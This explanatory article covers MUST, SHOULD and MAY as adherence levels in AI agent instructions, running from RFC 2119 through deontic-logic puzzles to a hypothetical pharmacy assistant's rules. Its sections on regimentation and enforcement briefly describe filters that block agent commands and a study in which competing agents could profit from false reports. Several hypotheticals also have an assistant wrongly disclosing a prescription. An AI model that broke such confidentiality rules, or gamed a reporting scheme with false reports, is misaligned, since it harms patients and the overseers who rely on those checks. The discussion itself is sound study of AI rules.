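# MUST, SHOULD and MAY as levels of adherence in rules for AI systems

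## The levels and where they come from

Writers of technical rules use MUST, SHOULD, MAY and their negations to mark a rule's adherence level, which is how binding the rule is. A MUST rule has no exceptions, a SHOULD rule allows the reader to depart from it for a good enough reason, and a MAY rule leaves the choice to the reader. People who write instructions for language models have borrowed these words, usually in capitals, to separate what a model has to do in every case from what it has to do unless there is a good reason not to.

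The convention comes from the internet's technical standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops them, publishes its documents in a numbered series, the Requests for Comments or RFCs. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, set down the definitions that most later writers cite. The memo, RFC 2119, runs to three pages and covers five levels:

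| Level | Equivalent words | Core of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | REQUIRED, SHALL | "an absolute requirement of the specification" |
| MUST NOT | SHALL NOT | "an absolute prohibition of the specification" |
| SHOULD | RECOMMENDED | "there may exist valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore a particular item" |
| SHOULD NOT | NOT RECOMMENDED | valid reasons may exist when "the particular behavior is acceptable or even useful" |
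| MAY | OPTIONAL | "truly optional" |

A specification is a document that describes how software has to behave so that other software can work with it. An "absolute" requirement is therefore absolute only for those who claim to follow that document. A program that ignores a MUST may run well on its own, but it does not conform to the specification. Bradner adds that the force of the words also depends on the standing of the document they appear in, so a MUST in an optional standard binds only those who adopt that standard.

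SHOULD is stricter than the everyday word. Anyone who departs from a SHOULD has to understand the full implications and weigh them carefully first, and a similar requirement applies to SHOULD NOT. MAY gives one party an option, but it also obliges everyone who deals with that party to accommodate either choice. In Bradner's example, one vendor includes a feature because its market wants it, and another vendor leaves it out. Both choices are allowed, but each vendor's product MUST be prepared to work with the other's, perhaps with reduced functionality.

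### Why engineers needed the words

A network protocol works only if independently written programs agree on it, and in the 1980s they often did not. In *Requirements for Internet Hosts*, which tells makers of internet software what a connected computer has to do, Braden (1989) admitted that most existing implementations fell short in some way. He also explained that a bare list of requirements would be dangerous because some features matter more than others, some are optional, and a vendor with a restricted setting in mind may have valid reasons to do something else.

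He was wary of that last excuse, though. An office network loses few packets and keeps them in order, so a vendor can sell cheap software that works well there but badly once the office connects to the rest of the internet. A specification therefore needs requirements of different force, so that it can allow harmless deviations and forbid those that harm others.

Braden capitalised MUST, SHOULD and MAY, defined them, and tied them to grades of compliance. Software that breaks any MUST for the protocols it implements is not compliant. Software that satisfies every MUST but not every SHOULD is "conditionally compliant", and software that satisfies every MUST and every SHOULD is "unconditionally compliant". MAYs do not affect the grade.

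The group behind the document argued for a long time about which level each item deserved. Braden (1989), in *A Perspective on the Host Requirements RFCs*, counted seven formal meetings in 20 months, about 20 drafts and about three megabytes of email. The group ranked interoperability clearly first among its goals and architectural purity last. It therefore required that the "time to live" of a packet, the limit after which the network discards it, be adjustable. Some vendors had built in a limit that was too small, which caused serious connection failures. The group only recommended that applications accept a numerical address in place of a computer's name, since leaving this feature out mostly affects the user who wanted to type the number.

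On some issues the members never agreed. Some argued for MUST or SHOULD and others, "with equal fervor", for MUST NOT or SHOULD NOT, so the published text uses MAY. One such issue was whether a computer should answer a test message addressed to every machine on its network. A MAY in a specification can therefore mean either that the group thought both choices were harmless or that it failed to agree, and readers cannot tell which from the word alone.

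For several years each document carried its own definitions. RFC 2068 repeated the wording of an earlier specification, as Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Requirements* shows, but others changed it. RFC 1812, in the text that Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia reproduces, has a stricter MUST, whose violation is a fundamental error that nothing can justify. It also adds a level, MUST IMPLEMENT, for features that a product has to contain but need not switch on by default. Bradner had a common list in draft by September 1996, and the final version appeared the following March. He described it as an amalgam of definitions from earlier RFCs, and its wording is inconsistent in places. In the 1989 definition, the implications of ignoring a SHOULD "should be understood". The 1997 list has "must be" in its entry for SHOULD but still has "should" in its entry for SHOULD NOT. The difference may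 well be an accident of combining earlier definitions.

Bradner also gave advice on using the words, which people who borrow his definitions often omit. He wanted authors to use them sparingly, only where interoperation requires it or where the behaviour could cause harm, and never to impose a method that interoperation does not need. For rules that affect security, he asked authors to explain what happens if someone disregards them, because most implementors had not taken part in the discussions that produced them. Later IETF amendments cover capital letters (RFC 8174) and, in 2025, the use of SHOULD.

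### How the words reached AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a payment system. Its developers can fix each step in code, which is predictable but takes hundreds of lines to change. They can also let the model choose its own steps, which copes better with surprises but is hard to steer. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* offers a middle course. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services (AWS). An SOP, or standard operating procedure, is a text file that sets out a task in steps, with constraints marked MUST, SHOULD or MAY as defined in RFC 2119. Kothari's *How to write a process for an AI agent (not a human)* dates the release to November 2025.

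The format began at Amazon, where an agent would perform well in development but behave quite differently on real work. Teams there now use thousands of these procedures for tasks such as code review and incident response. In an example from Strands Agents, an agent has to document a codebase, and the procedure includes a constraint that it MUST check that the folder exists before going on. The agent checks and reports that it has done so. The same file can serve as a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), as a "skill" that a model loads when a task needs it, or as a steering file in a programming tool.

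Other authors have done the same in AGENTS.md files, where programmers leave standing instructions for coding agents. *RFC 2119 for Agents.md* gives the example "It would be great if you could try", which is a polite request to a colleague but, as an instruction to a model, could be a rule, a preference or neither. A keyword removes that ambiguity, though not all ambiguity. skills.sh's *RFC 2119 Keywords for SOPs* goes too far when it says that agents can execute instructions "deterministically", meaning in the same way every time. SHOULD is defined as requiring the reader to weigh the circumstances, and the same file leaves MAY to the agent's discretion, so the claim cannot be right for either. Whether the keywords change what agents do at all has to be tested, and Strands Agents gives no measurements.

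An engineer who reads a SHOULD in an RFC can think about it for a week, ask the people who wrote it, and then build the decision into a product that behaves the same way from then on. An agent's model has to weigh a SHOULD in its instructions during a task, usually with no one to ask, and has to weigh it again in the next conversation.

### Seven rules for a pharmacy's assistant

Suppose a company builds an assistant for pharmacies and gives it some rules. The operator, a pharmacy that runs the assistant on its website, adds others. The company outranks the operator. Rank here means the standing of a rule's author relative to other authors.

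- R1 (operator): The assistant MUST answer questions about orders.
- R2 (company): The assistant MUST NOT tell anyone but the patient what was prescribed.
- R3 (operator): The assistant MUST keep its replies under 100 words.
- R4 (company): The assistant SHOULD give the safety warnings for each medicine it names.
- R5 (operator): The assistant MAY refund up to $50.
- R6 (company): The assistant SHOULD NOT refund without a receipt.
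- R7 (company): The assistant SHOULD settle a complaint in the first conversation.

R4 shows the parts of a rule most clearly. The addressee is the assistant, the condition is that the assistant names a medicine, the act is giving the safety warnings for that medicine, the level is SHOULD, and the author is the company. Each part can change while the others stay the same. If the condition became "each medicine the patient asks about", the assistant could mention a drug the patient hadn't asked about without giving its warnings. If the operator had written R4, the act and the level would be the same, but the rule would have less standing.

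Authors often leave a part out. R3 has no condition, so it covers every reply. R1 has a condition in its wording, since it applies only when somebody asks. The addressee is the easiest part to omit. Contributors to *RfcKeywords*, a page on the wiki of the web standards consortium W3C, argued over whether a requirement needs one. One camp held that "MUST is for agents", meaning things that can act. On this view, a well-formed requirement names something that has to conform, an operation it has to perform and the conditions for it, so "X MUST do Y" is better than "X MUST be Y". Others found the keywords useful for marking requirements on documents as well, and the page's author was not convinced that this wider use did any harm.

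The narrower form seems worth the trouble for an assistant. "Safety warnings MUST be available" could apply to the assistant, the web designer or the pharmacist, and a model cannot determine from the wording whether it has to provide them.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Philosophers studied the notions behind the levels long before there were networks. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Let p stand for a statement such as "the assistant answers the question". Logicians write Op for "it is obligatory that p", O(not p) for the prohibition of p, and Pp for the permission. They need only one of these notions as a starting point. On the usual definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces back to Ockham in European thought,

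Pp = not O(not p).

An act is permitted exactly when it is not obligatory to omit it. The assistant has permission to mention a cheaper brand if it has no obligation to keep quiet about it. The definition also lets us define obligation in terms of permission. If "not p" replaces p, P(not p) becomes not O(not not p), which is the same as not Op. So an act is obligatory exactly when there is no permission to omit it.

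The pattern matches the logic of necessity, in which "possible" means "not necessarily not". Scholars in the Islamic world had noticed such parallels by the tenth century, and G. H. von Wright built the first influential symbolic system on them in 1951. The parallel fails in one place, because whatever is necessary is also true, but an obligatory act may never happen if people or programs break the rules.

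A traditional classification accompanies these definitions, in which every act is exactly one of obligatory, prohibited or optional. An optional act, or option, is one that the addressee is permitted both to do and to omit: not Op and not O(not p). An option is therefore neither obligatory nor prohibited. However, the definitions allow an act to be both obligatory and prohibited. Logicians rule this out with a separate assumption, not (Op and O(not p)), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the traditional classification holds if and only if this assumption does.

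MUST, MUST NOT and MAY fit this scheme fairly well. SHOULD does not, because the scheme has only one grade of obligation, and SHOULD is neither a full obligation nor an option.

The symbols also don't distinguish issuing a rule from stating that a rule exists. When the operator writes R5 into the system prompt, the operator is giving the assistant permission. When an employee tells a customer "the assistant may refund up to $50", she is describing the rules, and her statement is false if the operator cut the limit to $20 last week. The operator's sentence could be unwise, but it could not be false in that way. Logic applies to statements that are true or false, so it is safest to read Op as a statement about which rules are in force. Logic does not prevent two authors, or one careless author, from issuing rules that nobody can obey at the same time.

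An assistant receives rules and reports of rules in the same stream of text. If a customer types "the company allows refunds without a receipt", the sentence looks like a rule but is at most a report of one, and the assistant may have good reason to doubt it.

The seven rules raise two questions. One is what each level means when its rule stands alone. For example, what is a valid reason to leave out a warning under R4, and has an assistant that never refunds anybody done anything wrong under R5?

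The other is what the assistant has to do when the rules clash. A woman asks which medicines are in her father's order, and R1 calls for an answer that R2 forbids. A patient asks about six medicines at once, and the warnings do not fit into 100 words, so R3 and R4 conflict. R3 has the higher level, but R4 has the higher-ranking author. A customer with no receipt complains about a $30 item and insists on a refund today. R5 permits the refund, R6 advises against it, and R7, which has the same author and level as R6, favours it.

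## MUST: the absolute requirement

Under R2, the pharmacy's assistant MUST NOT tell anyone but the patient what the doctor prescribed. The prohibition is absolute, so R2 forbids the disclosure even if the patient's daughter is worried, polite and obviously telling the truth. But it is absolute only within the company's own document. R2 doesn't establish that the disclosure would be illegal or immoral, or that R2 overrides someone else's MUST. Bradner's definition also doesn't imply that everyone will comply with a MUST. He warns that the effects on security of not implementing one "may be very subtle", which would be a pointless warning if everyone complied.

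An absolute rule can still be narrow. R2, for example, exempts the patient. If the company also wants the assistant to tell an emergency doctor what an unconscious patient has been taking, it has to change R2 to "anyone but the patient or a doctor treating the patient in an emergency". The new rule is just as absolute but covers fewer cases. If R2 were a SHOULD NOT, the assistant could recognise the exception by itself. Whoever writes a MUST has to think of the exceptions beforehand, and a writer who can't list them has probably picked the wrong level.

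### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic defines "obligatory" in terms of ideal situations, which are possible situations where nobody breaks any of the rules. If p is a statement such as "the assistant answers", then Op ("p is obligatory") is true when p holds in every ideal situation, and Pp ("p is permitted") is true when p holds in at least one. The logic assumes that at least one ideal situation exists, so it must be possible to obey all the rules together. The actual situation need not be ideal, so Op can be true even when p is false, as happens when someone breaks a rule.

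Write p → q for "if p, then q", which logicians count as false only when p is true and q is false. Standard deontic logic adds three principles to ordinary logic:

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom K | O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | If "if p, then q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory |
| Axiom D | not (Op and O(not p)) | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden |
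| Necessitation | If p is a theorem, Op is a theorem | Whatever logic alone guarantees is obligatory |

K holds because if q is true in every ideal situation where p is true, and p is true in all of them, then q is too. D requires at least one ideal situation to exist. If p were both obligatory and forbidden, p would have to be both true and false in that situation, which is impossible.

Necessitation is a strange principle because it makes anything that is true in every situation obligatory. "The assistant answers or it doesn't" is therefore an obligation, although nobody wrote such a rule. The principle also rules out a world without obligations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few logicians have tried hard to defend it for its own sake, and most accept it as a convenience. Nobody can break such an obligation, so on its own it does an engineer no harm.

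Combined with K, however, necessitation produces a principle called inheritance: if q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K turns that into Op → Oq. General rules would be of little use without something like this. For example, R2 doesn't mention daughters, but an assistant that tells nobody except the patient doesn't tell the patient's daughter, so by inheritance it must not tell her.

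### Ross's letter

Inheritance also produces obligations that nobody intended. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, gave an example in 1941. Let m stand for "you post the letter" and b for "you burn it".

1. Om (the rule)
2. m → (m or b) (a theorem of ordinary logic)
3. O(m or b) (from 1 and 2, by inheritance)

Someone who burns the letter fulfils the obligation in line 3 and can claim to have done at least one thing right.

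Defenders of the logic reply that line 3 doesn't give anyone permission to burn the letter, and that whoever burns it has still broken line 1. Others say that line 3 is true but misleading, because nobody who knew you had to post the letter would tell you to post it or burn it.

These replies seem good enough for the logic, but they don't protect a program that treats every derived obligation as a separate rule. Suppose a monitoring tool derives obligations from R1 and scores the assistant on how many it fulfils. One of these obligations is "answer the question or insult the customer", so an assistant that only insults the customer gets a point. The tool should score only the rules that people wrote, and use inheritance to work out whether an act breaks one of them. Some logicians reject inheritance, but they need another way to derive a rule about "the daughter" from a rule about "anyone".

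### A duty that begins with a breach

Roderick Chisholm's puzzle, from 1963, is more serious. It concerns contrary-to-duty rules, which state what is required once another rule has been broken, such as a fine for an overdue library book. Let the company add two rules to the seven:

- R8: An assistant that has disclosed a prescription MUST report the disclosure.
- R9: An assistant that has not disclosed a prescription MUST NOT report a disclosure.

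Now suppose the assistant has told the woman what her father takes. Let d stand for "the assistant discloses the prescription" and r for "the assistant reports a disclosure". The obvious translation into standard deontic logic leads to a contradiction:

1. O(not d) (R2)
2. O(not d → not r) (R9)
3. d → Or (R8)
4. d (what happened)
5. O(not d) → O(not r) (from 2, by K)
6. O(not r) (from 1 and 5)
7. Or (from 3 and 4)
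8. Or and O(not r) (from 6 and 7, contradicting D)

Yet the company's rules make perfect sense in English, and a new employee could follow them without trouble.

The contradiction may come from the translation, since lines 2 and 3 put the O in different places. Putting it in the same place in both removes the contradiction, but then one of the company's rules follows from the other lines, although in English each rule clearly adds something. If R8 becomes O(d → r), it follows from R2. No ideal situation contains a disclosure, so "if d, then r" is true in all of them, whatever r means. For the same reason, "If the assistant discloses a prescription, it deletes the log" becomes obligatory. If R9 instead becomes not d → O(not r), it follows from line 4 alone, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

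Another option is to drop axiom D and accept that obligations can clash. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives three reasons against this. The assistant would still have to both report and not report, which the company's rules don't seem to require. A single clash of this kind would also make everything obligatory. Finally, lines 1 and 7 combine into O(not d and r), which requires the assistant to keep the prescription secret and to report having disclosed it. Logicians call this the "pragmatic oddity".

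### Obligation given a condition

Standard deontic logic only divides situations into ideal and non-ideal. After a disclosure, every situation that remains is non-ideal, and the logic cannot rank one above another. Conditional, or dyadic, obligation adds a ranking. The formula O(q | p) means "q is obligatory given p". In Bengt Hansson's 1969 account, it is true when q holds in all the best situations in which p holds. A plain Op then means that p holds in the best situations overall.

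For the company's rules, the ranking could be:

| | No report | Report |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | best | third (a false alarm) |
| Disclosure | worst | second |

The best situation overall has no disclosure, as R2 requires. Among the situations without a disclosure, the best has no report, so O(not r | not d) is true and R9 holds. Among those with a disclosure, the best has a report, so O(r | d) is true and R8 holds. All of this is consistent with the assistant having disclosed the prescription. R8 also no longer follows from R2, since a company that wanted to avoid paperwork could swap the two entries in the bottom row without changing R2.

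The drawback is that O(r) doesn't follow from d and O(r | d). O(r) is about the best situations overall, and those contain nothing to report. Even after the breach, the assistant's unconditional obligations in this logic are not to disclose and not to report. Logicians call the missing step, from a true condition to the obligation that depends on it, factual detachment. Adding it without limits brings the contradiction back, because it gives O(r) while the ranking already supports a similar step from O(not d) and O(not r | not d) to O(not r).

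Many who use conditional obligation therefore allow the step only when the condition is settled, meaning nobody can still change it. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) describes the underlying idea that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from here, which may not be a perfect one. While the assistant is still drafting its message, it can delete the prescription, so R2 applies as usual. Once it has sent the message, the best world it can reach is one in which it reports the breach.

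A program that reasons in this way has to track which facts are settled and keep a separate record of violations. If it considers only situations that are still reachable, then once the message has been sent, all of them include the disclosure, and the program can no longer derive that the disclosure was forbidden.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones use two kinds of obligation to keep the broken rule in their account. In their system the assistant has an ideal obligation neither to disclose nor to report, and an actual obligation to report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of which obligation is supposed to guide action. They can't both guide it, since nobody can fulfil both. They also seem to be ordinary obligations that apply at different times, rather than different kinds of obligation. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) lets a rule produce an obligation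 only if the obligation is consistent with the known facts. For example, when nothing is known about what someone has done, she ought not to kill, but if she does kill, she ought to kill gently.

That last example comes from James Forrester, who published his puzzle of gentle murder in 1984. It is harder than Chisholm's in one respect. A report comes after the disclosure, so one can try to separate the two obligations by time, but killing gently is a way of killing, so both happen at once. The pharmacy's version would be a rule that if the assistant discloses a prescription, it MUST do so in an encrypted message. If the assistant does disclose one, then in standard deontic logic it is obligatory to disclose the prescription in an encrypted message. Doing that entails disclosing it, so by inheritance the disclosure itself is obligatory, which contradicts R2.

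Conditional obligation removes the contradiction. The best situations with a disclosure use encryption, but the best situations overall have no disclosure. Forrester's case also shows why unlimited factual detachment is dangerous. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it would make a slightly lesser wrong obligatory just because someone is going to commit an avoidable wrong, even though the person could still avoid both. An assistant that is about to disclose a prescription should stop, and a rule about encryption shouldn't give it a reason to go ahead.

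### Rules that a system makes impossible to break

These puzzles arise only because the assistant can break a MUST, which a developer can sometimes prevent. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, distinguishes regimentation, which makes violations impossible by construction, from enforcement, which detects and punishes them. He proposes a system for buildings that checks AI agents' commands before they reach the equipment, so that a command that breaks the rules "does not execute".

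R3, the limit of 100 words, is easy to regiment because ordinary code can count the words and refuse to send a longer reply. For R2, the developer could block the assistant's access to a prescription until the patient has logged in. That works as long as the pharmacy's database is the only source of the information. If the patient mentions a heart drug in the chat and his daughter then takes over the keyboard, the assistant already has the information. A filter on outgoing messages would have to detect that "I can't discuss his heart medicine" reveals that he takes one.

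Ghoroghi acknowledges that a checker can make mistakes, since its sensors may drift and its model of the building may be wrong. He wants people to audit it and to have some recourse when it wrongly blocks or permits a command. A company that regiments R2 should still keep R8, because its filter can also fail. R8 has no effect while the filter works, and it specifies what the assistant should do next if the filter fails.

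Enforcement leaves the agent able to break the rule but attaches consequences to doing so. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), several language-model agents compete for rewards and receive the rules in their prompts. Agents can report one another, and a removed agent earns nothing more. The simplest version of the system removes every reported agent. Since one agent's gain is another's loss in these environments, an agent could gain from a false report, so a system like this needs its own version of R9. The paper also examines more robust mechanisms.

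Some logicians define obligation in terms of the consequences of a breach. For Alan Ross Anderson, p is obligatory when failing to do p necessarily makes someone liable to a sanction. Liability is a better criterion than actual punishment, because a breach can go unnoticed and therefore unpunished. However, the definition yields the theorems of standard deontic logic, so it also faces Alf Ross's and Chisholm's puzzles.

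A MUST in a system prompt, such as the one in R2, tells the model that the rule has no exceptions, but it doesn't block a message that breaks the rule (regimentation) or impose a penalty for sending it (enforcement). *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older multi-agent systems, whose designers wrote the rules in logic and had programs enforce them, with agents built on language models, which follow looser rules in ordinary language and may correct themselves by reasoning about those rules.

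### Giving violations a cost

Programmers can encode rules in answer set programming (ASP), where a solver looks for answer sets, which are consistent collections of conclusions that satisfy the rules. An ordinary constraint rejects any answer set that violates it. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) encodes obligations as such constraints, so "p is obligatory" rejects every answer set that lacks p.

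They argue that their approach resolves the paradoxes of deontic logic. But if R2 is a constraint and the program contains the fact that the assistant has disclosed a prescription, the program has no answer set unless the programmer switches R2 off for that case, which their method allows. Their encoding also turns O(p → q) and p → Oq into the same constraint, although Chisholm's puzzle depends on the difference between them. The programmer has to preserve that difference by tracking the situation in which the condition holds.

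*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) starts from the observation that people can usually break norms, unlike other constraints. A weak constraint adds a penalty to an answer set that violates it instead of rejecting the set, and the solver returns the answer sets with the lowest penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a tier (which the paper calls a "level", unrelated to adherence levels). The solver minimises the penalty in the highest tier first and uses lower tiers only to break ties.

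Each answer set of their program specifies which acts are obligatory, which are forbidden and which the agent does. Ordinary constraints ensure that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, and that the agent does everything obligatory and nothing forbidden. The rules themselves are weak constraints. "Post the letter" adds a penalty to any answer set in which posting the letter isn't obligatory. So no answer set contains an obligation that the agent has broken. If the agent can't or won't comply, the solver drops the obligation and incurs the penalty. A small penalty in the lowest tier for each obligation or prohibition keeps the solver from adding ones that no rule calls for.

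In the example of Ross's letter, the solver finds two answer sets. In both, posting the letter is obligatory and burning it is not. The sets differ only in whether the agent also burns the letter, and adding a constraint that nobody can both burn and post it rules out the set in which the agent does both. The paradox disappears largely because the program attaches obligations to single acts and doesn't derive every compound statement that follows from them.

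Hatschka and colleagues illustrate contrary-to-duty rules with a puzzle related to Forrester's. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea is an exception and may have a fence of any colour. In standard deontic logic, the second rule leads to an obligation to have a fence, since a white fence is a fence. Rewriting the first two rules as "there may be a fence if it is white" would turn a repair into an exception, because white paint makes the situation less bad but the fence still shouldn't be there. Their encoding adds a penalty when a cottage away from the sea has a fence and there is no obligation for the fence to be white. When they tested a seaside cottage with a fence, no answer set required white paint.

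The same method works for R2, R8 and R9. Once the assistant has disclosed the prescription, the solver can't keep the disclosure forbidden, so it drops R2's prohibition and incurs a penalty. It avoids a further penalty by making the report obligatory. R9 doesn't apply, and there is no contradiction. But the answer set now lists the disclosure as not forbidden, and the only trace of the breach is the penalty. Anyone who reads the conclusions without the penalty could think R2 allowed the disclosure.

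With these penalties, a MUST in the highest tier is absolute only relative to the rules in lower tiers. No number of violations in a lower tier can outweigh one in a higher tier, but the solver can violate one rule to satisfy another in the same tier.

Hatschka and colleagues tested the method on the video game Pac-man, using it to filter the moves of an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). In the "vegan" version, Pac-man must not eat ghosts. Over 1,000 games, the agent ate about three ghosts per 100 games, compared with about four for an earlier filter based on a different logic, and the new filter was faster. Some violations occurred when two edible ghosts trapped Pac-man and every move led to one of them. In the "vegetarian" version, where only the blue ghost is off limits, the agent won 90.6% of its games, compared with 94.0% with the earlier filter,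 probably because it avoided the blue ghost even when that meant losing.

The paper notes that complicated sets of rules need long programs and that rules about maintaining a condition are awkward to encode. Its example is "See to it that the child stays dry", which requires somebody not only to avoid pouring water on the child but also to keep the child indoors when it is about to rain. R2 would raise the same difficulty if the company had written "prescriptions MUST stay confidential". The assistant would then have to do more than keep quiet. It might have to clear the chat before the next person sat down at a shared computer.

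## SHOULD: the requirement that allows exceptions

Under R4, the pharmacy's assistant SHOULD give the safety warnings for each medicine it names. Bradner's definition allows it to omit a warning for a valid reason that it has weighed carefully, but doesn't specify what makes a reason valid. The definition also leaves unclear what the assistant has done wrong, if anything, when it omits a warning for no reason, or when a good reason existed but the assistant didn't think of it.

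Engineers lived with this vagueness for decades, and some of them used SHOULD to avoid a decision. In March 2025 the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which reviews and approves the IETF's standards, published a statement on the keywords because their use had become "less crisp". The IESG (2025) points out that a SHOULD gives the reader a choice, so the author ought to supply the information needed to make it well. "You SHOULD do X" is more useful when it also explains what happens otherwise and why that is worse. For R4, the company could add "because a patient who doesn't know that her tablets cause drowsiness may drive after taking them". An assistant that knows the rule's purpose may recognise a case where that purpose doesn't apply.

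The statement also describes two misuses of SHOULD. One is choosing it only to avoid committing to a MUST, as the company would if its lawyers couldn't agree on R2 and softened it to a SHOULD NOT. The other is using it merely to express a preference. If the choice doesn't affect whether systems work together, MAY or no keyword is probably better. R7, on settling complaints in the first conversation, would be a misuse of the second kind if the company wanted it only because it finds short records tidier. The IESG's October 2025 revision added a point about diagrams but didn't change this guidance.

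Sometimes an author uses SHOULD so that older products keep working during a change. The IESG then prefers the author to state that this is the only legitimate reason to deviate. That is good advice, but a rule with a complete list of exceptions is really a MUST that applies in fewer cases. SHOULD is most useful where the author can explain why the rule matters but can't foresee every exception.

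Members of the IETF's mailing list ran into the same difficulty in August 2025, in a thread called *Question about BCP 14 / RFC 8174*. John Klensin wanted authors to write "SHOULD ... unless" more often. His example was that you should look both ways before crossing the road unless a dangerous animal is chasing you. Carsten Bormann replied that reviewers already look for this, and that a language model could help. He had asked one to find recommendations without stated exceptions in RFC 8949, which defines a data format, and it had found some in two sections. But Bormann defended one of them, a warning against defining a certain kind of label. The only exception he could suggest was "unless the benefits significantly exceed the drawbacks", which wouldn't give a reader much guidance.

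A SHOULD usually has unwritten exceptions. Philosophers, linguists and programmers have developed several accounts of such requirements, and these accounts differ on what R4 requires.

### Weak necessity

Linguists say that "ought" and "should" express weak necessity, because they are weaker than "must". The usual account starts from Angelika Kratzer's work on words such as "must" and "can". She ranks the situations under consideration by an ordering source, which is a set of ideals such as laws, aims or a company's rules. "Must p" is true when p holds in all the highest-ranked situations.

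That leaves no obvious place for "ought". Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou made room for it in 2008 by adding a second ordering source. The first ordering picks out the acceptable situations, and the second ranks them. "Must p" then means that p holds in all the acceptable situations, and "ought p" means that p holds in all the best of them. They also found that many languages have no separate word for "ought". *A square of necessities* describes how these languages mark the verb for "must" instead, much as French turns "doit" into "devrait".

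For the pharmacy, the MUST rules determine which replies are acceptable, and the SHOULD rules rank them. Under R4, the best acceptable replies all contain the warnings.

The analysis fits ordinary speech best. McNamara had already proposed much the same structure in *Must I Do What I Ought?* (1996), using the example of two colleagues driving to work. They can take either of two exits, but the passenger remembers that a bridge on the second route is closed. At the first exit he says, "You ought to turn here". This is true but misleading, because it suggests that the other exit would do. He should have said "You must turn here". Similarly, a company that writes SHOULD when it means MUST suggests an option it didn't intend to give.

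McNamara's main target is the assumption that "ought" is the obligation of deontic logic. If SHOULD were this O, the usual definition of permission, Pp = not O(not p), would turn R4 into a MUST:

1. The assistant SHOULD give the warnings (R4).
2. If it SHOULD give them, it has no permission to leave them out (the usual definition).
3. If it has no permission to leave them out, it MUST give them (what "must" means).
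4. The assistant MUST give the warnings (from 1, 2 and 3).

McNamara argues that "must" fits the usual definition of obligation, which is that people aren't permitted to do otherwise. "Ought" doesn't fit it, because people are often permitted not to do what they ought to do. His logic therefore has separate operators for the two. Each obeys the principles of standard deontic logic, and whatever one must do, one also ought to do.

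McNamara argues that "You ought to keep your promise" sounds as strong as "must" because keeping a promise is usually something you must do anyway, so the example doesn't show that "ought" is ambiguous.

The ranking also leaves room for doing more than the minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts* accordingly has separate symbols for what one must do, what one ought to do and the least one can do. Suppose a patient asks which tablets she takes at night, and R4 is the only SHOULD that applies:

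| Notion | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Part of every acceptable reply | Answering the question |
| Ought | Part of all the best acceptable replies | Giving the warnings |
| The least one can do | Part of all the lowest-ranked acceptable replies | Leaving the warnings out |
| Beyond the call | Allowed, but the least one can do excludes it | Giving the warnings |
| Permissibly suboptimal | Allowed, although one ought not to do it | Leaving the warnings out |
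| Indifferent | Present in some replies and absent from others at every rank | Saying "good evening" |

Giving the warnings counts both as what the assistant ought to do and as going beyond the call of duty, like staying late to help a colleague. This fits Braden's old grades of compliance quite well, because software that satisfied only the MUSTs still counted as "conditionally compliant". It fits Bradner's definition badly, because that definition requires a valid, carefully weighed reason for not following a SHOULD, and nobody needs such a reason for not going beyond the call of duty.

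The ranking is also open to dispute. Björnsson and Shanklin (2014), in *‘Must’, ‘Ought’ and the Structure of Standards*, argue that important earlier analyses capture only some of the differences between "must" and "ought". They associate "must" with a standard that an act either meets or doesn't, and "ought" with a scale. *Weak Necessity* compares two ways of grading necessity, by probability and by priorities, and finds that they have complementary strengths. A company that writes R4 presumably has priorities in mind, rather than a prediction that the assistant will probably give the warnings.

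McNamara's logic also has a weaker version in which some acceptable alternatives can't be ranked against each other. In that version, two OUGHTs can conflict, but two MUSTs still can't. This seems right for R6 and R7, which conflict when a customer without a receipt wants a refund, but the company has no guarantee that its MUST rules won't conflict too.

### Ideal and sub-ideal situations

McNamara knew of only one earlier attempt in deontic logic to distinguish "must" from "ought", Jones and Pörn's *‘Ought’ and ‘Must’* (1986). The year before, they had published a logic that considers both ideal situations and sub-ideal ones, in which someone breaks at least one rule. Libal and Pascucci (2018) explain in *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* that "ought p" in this logic means that p holds in every ideal situation and fails in at least one sub-ideal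 situation. The second condition removes the strangest obligations of standard deontic logic. For example, "the assistant answers or it doesn't" no longer ought to be the case, because it is true in every situation.

However, the definition doesn't separate the adherence levels. It applies to R4, since some sub-ideal situations lack the warnings, and equally to R2, since some contain a disclosure. It captures that people can break a rule, but not how strongly the rule binds them.

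Kjos-Hanssen (2016), in *Models of the Chisholm set*, describes a stronger operator in the same logic, one that covers whatever holds in all the ideal and all the sub-ideal situations. It would be a poor translation of MUST. The logic counts the actual situation as either ideal or sub-ideal, so anything the operator covers is actually true, and a MUST of this kind could never be broken. It would describe regimentation, in which the system makes violations impossible. For McNamara, "must" also implies "ought", but this MUST would exclude "ought", which requires that failure be possible.

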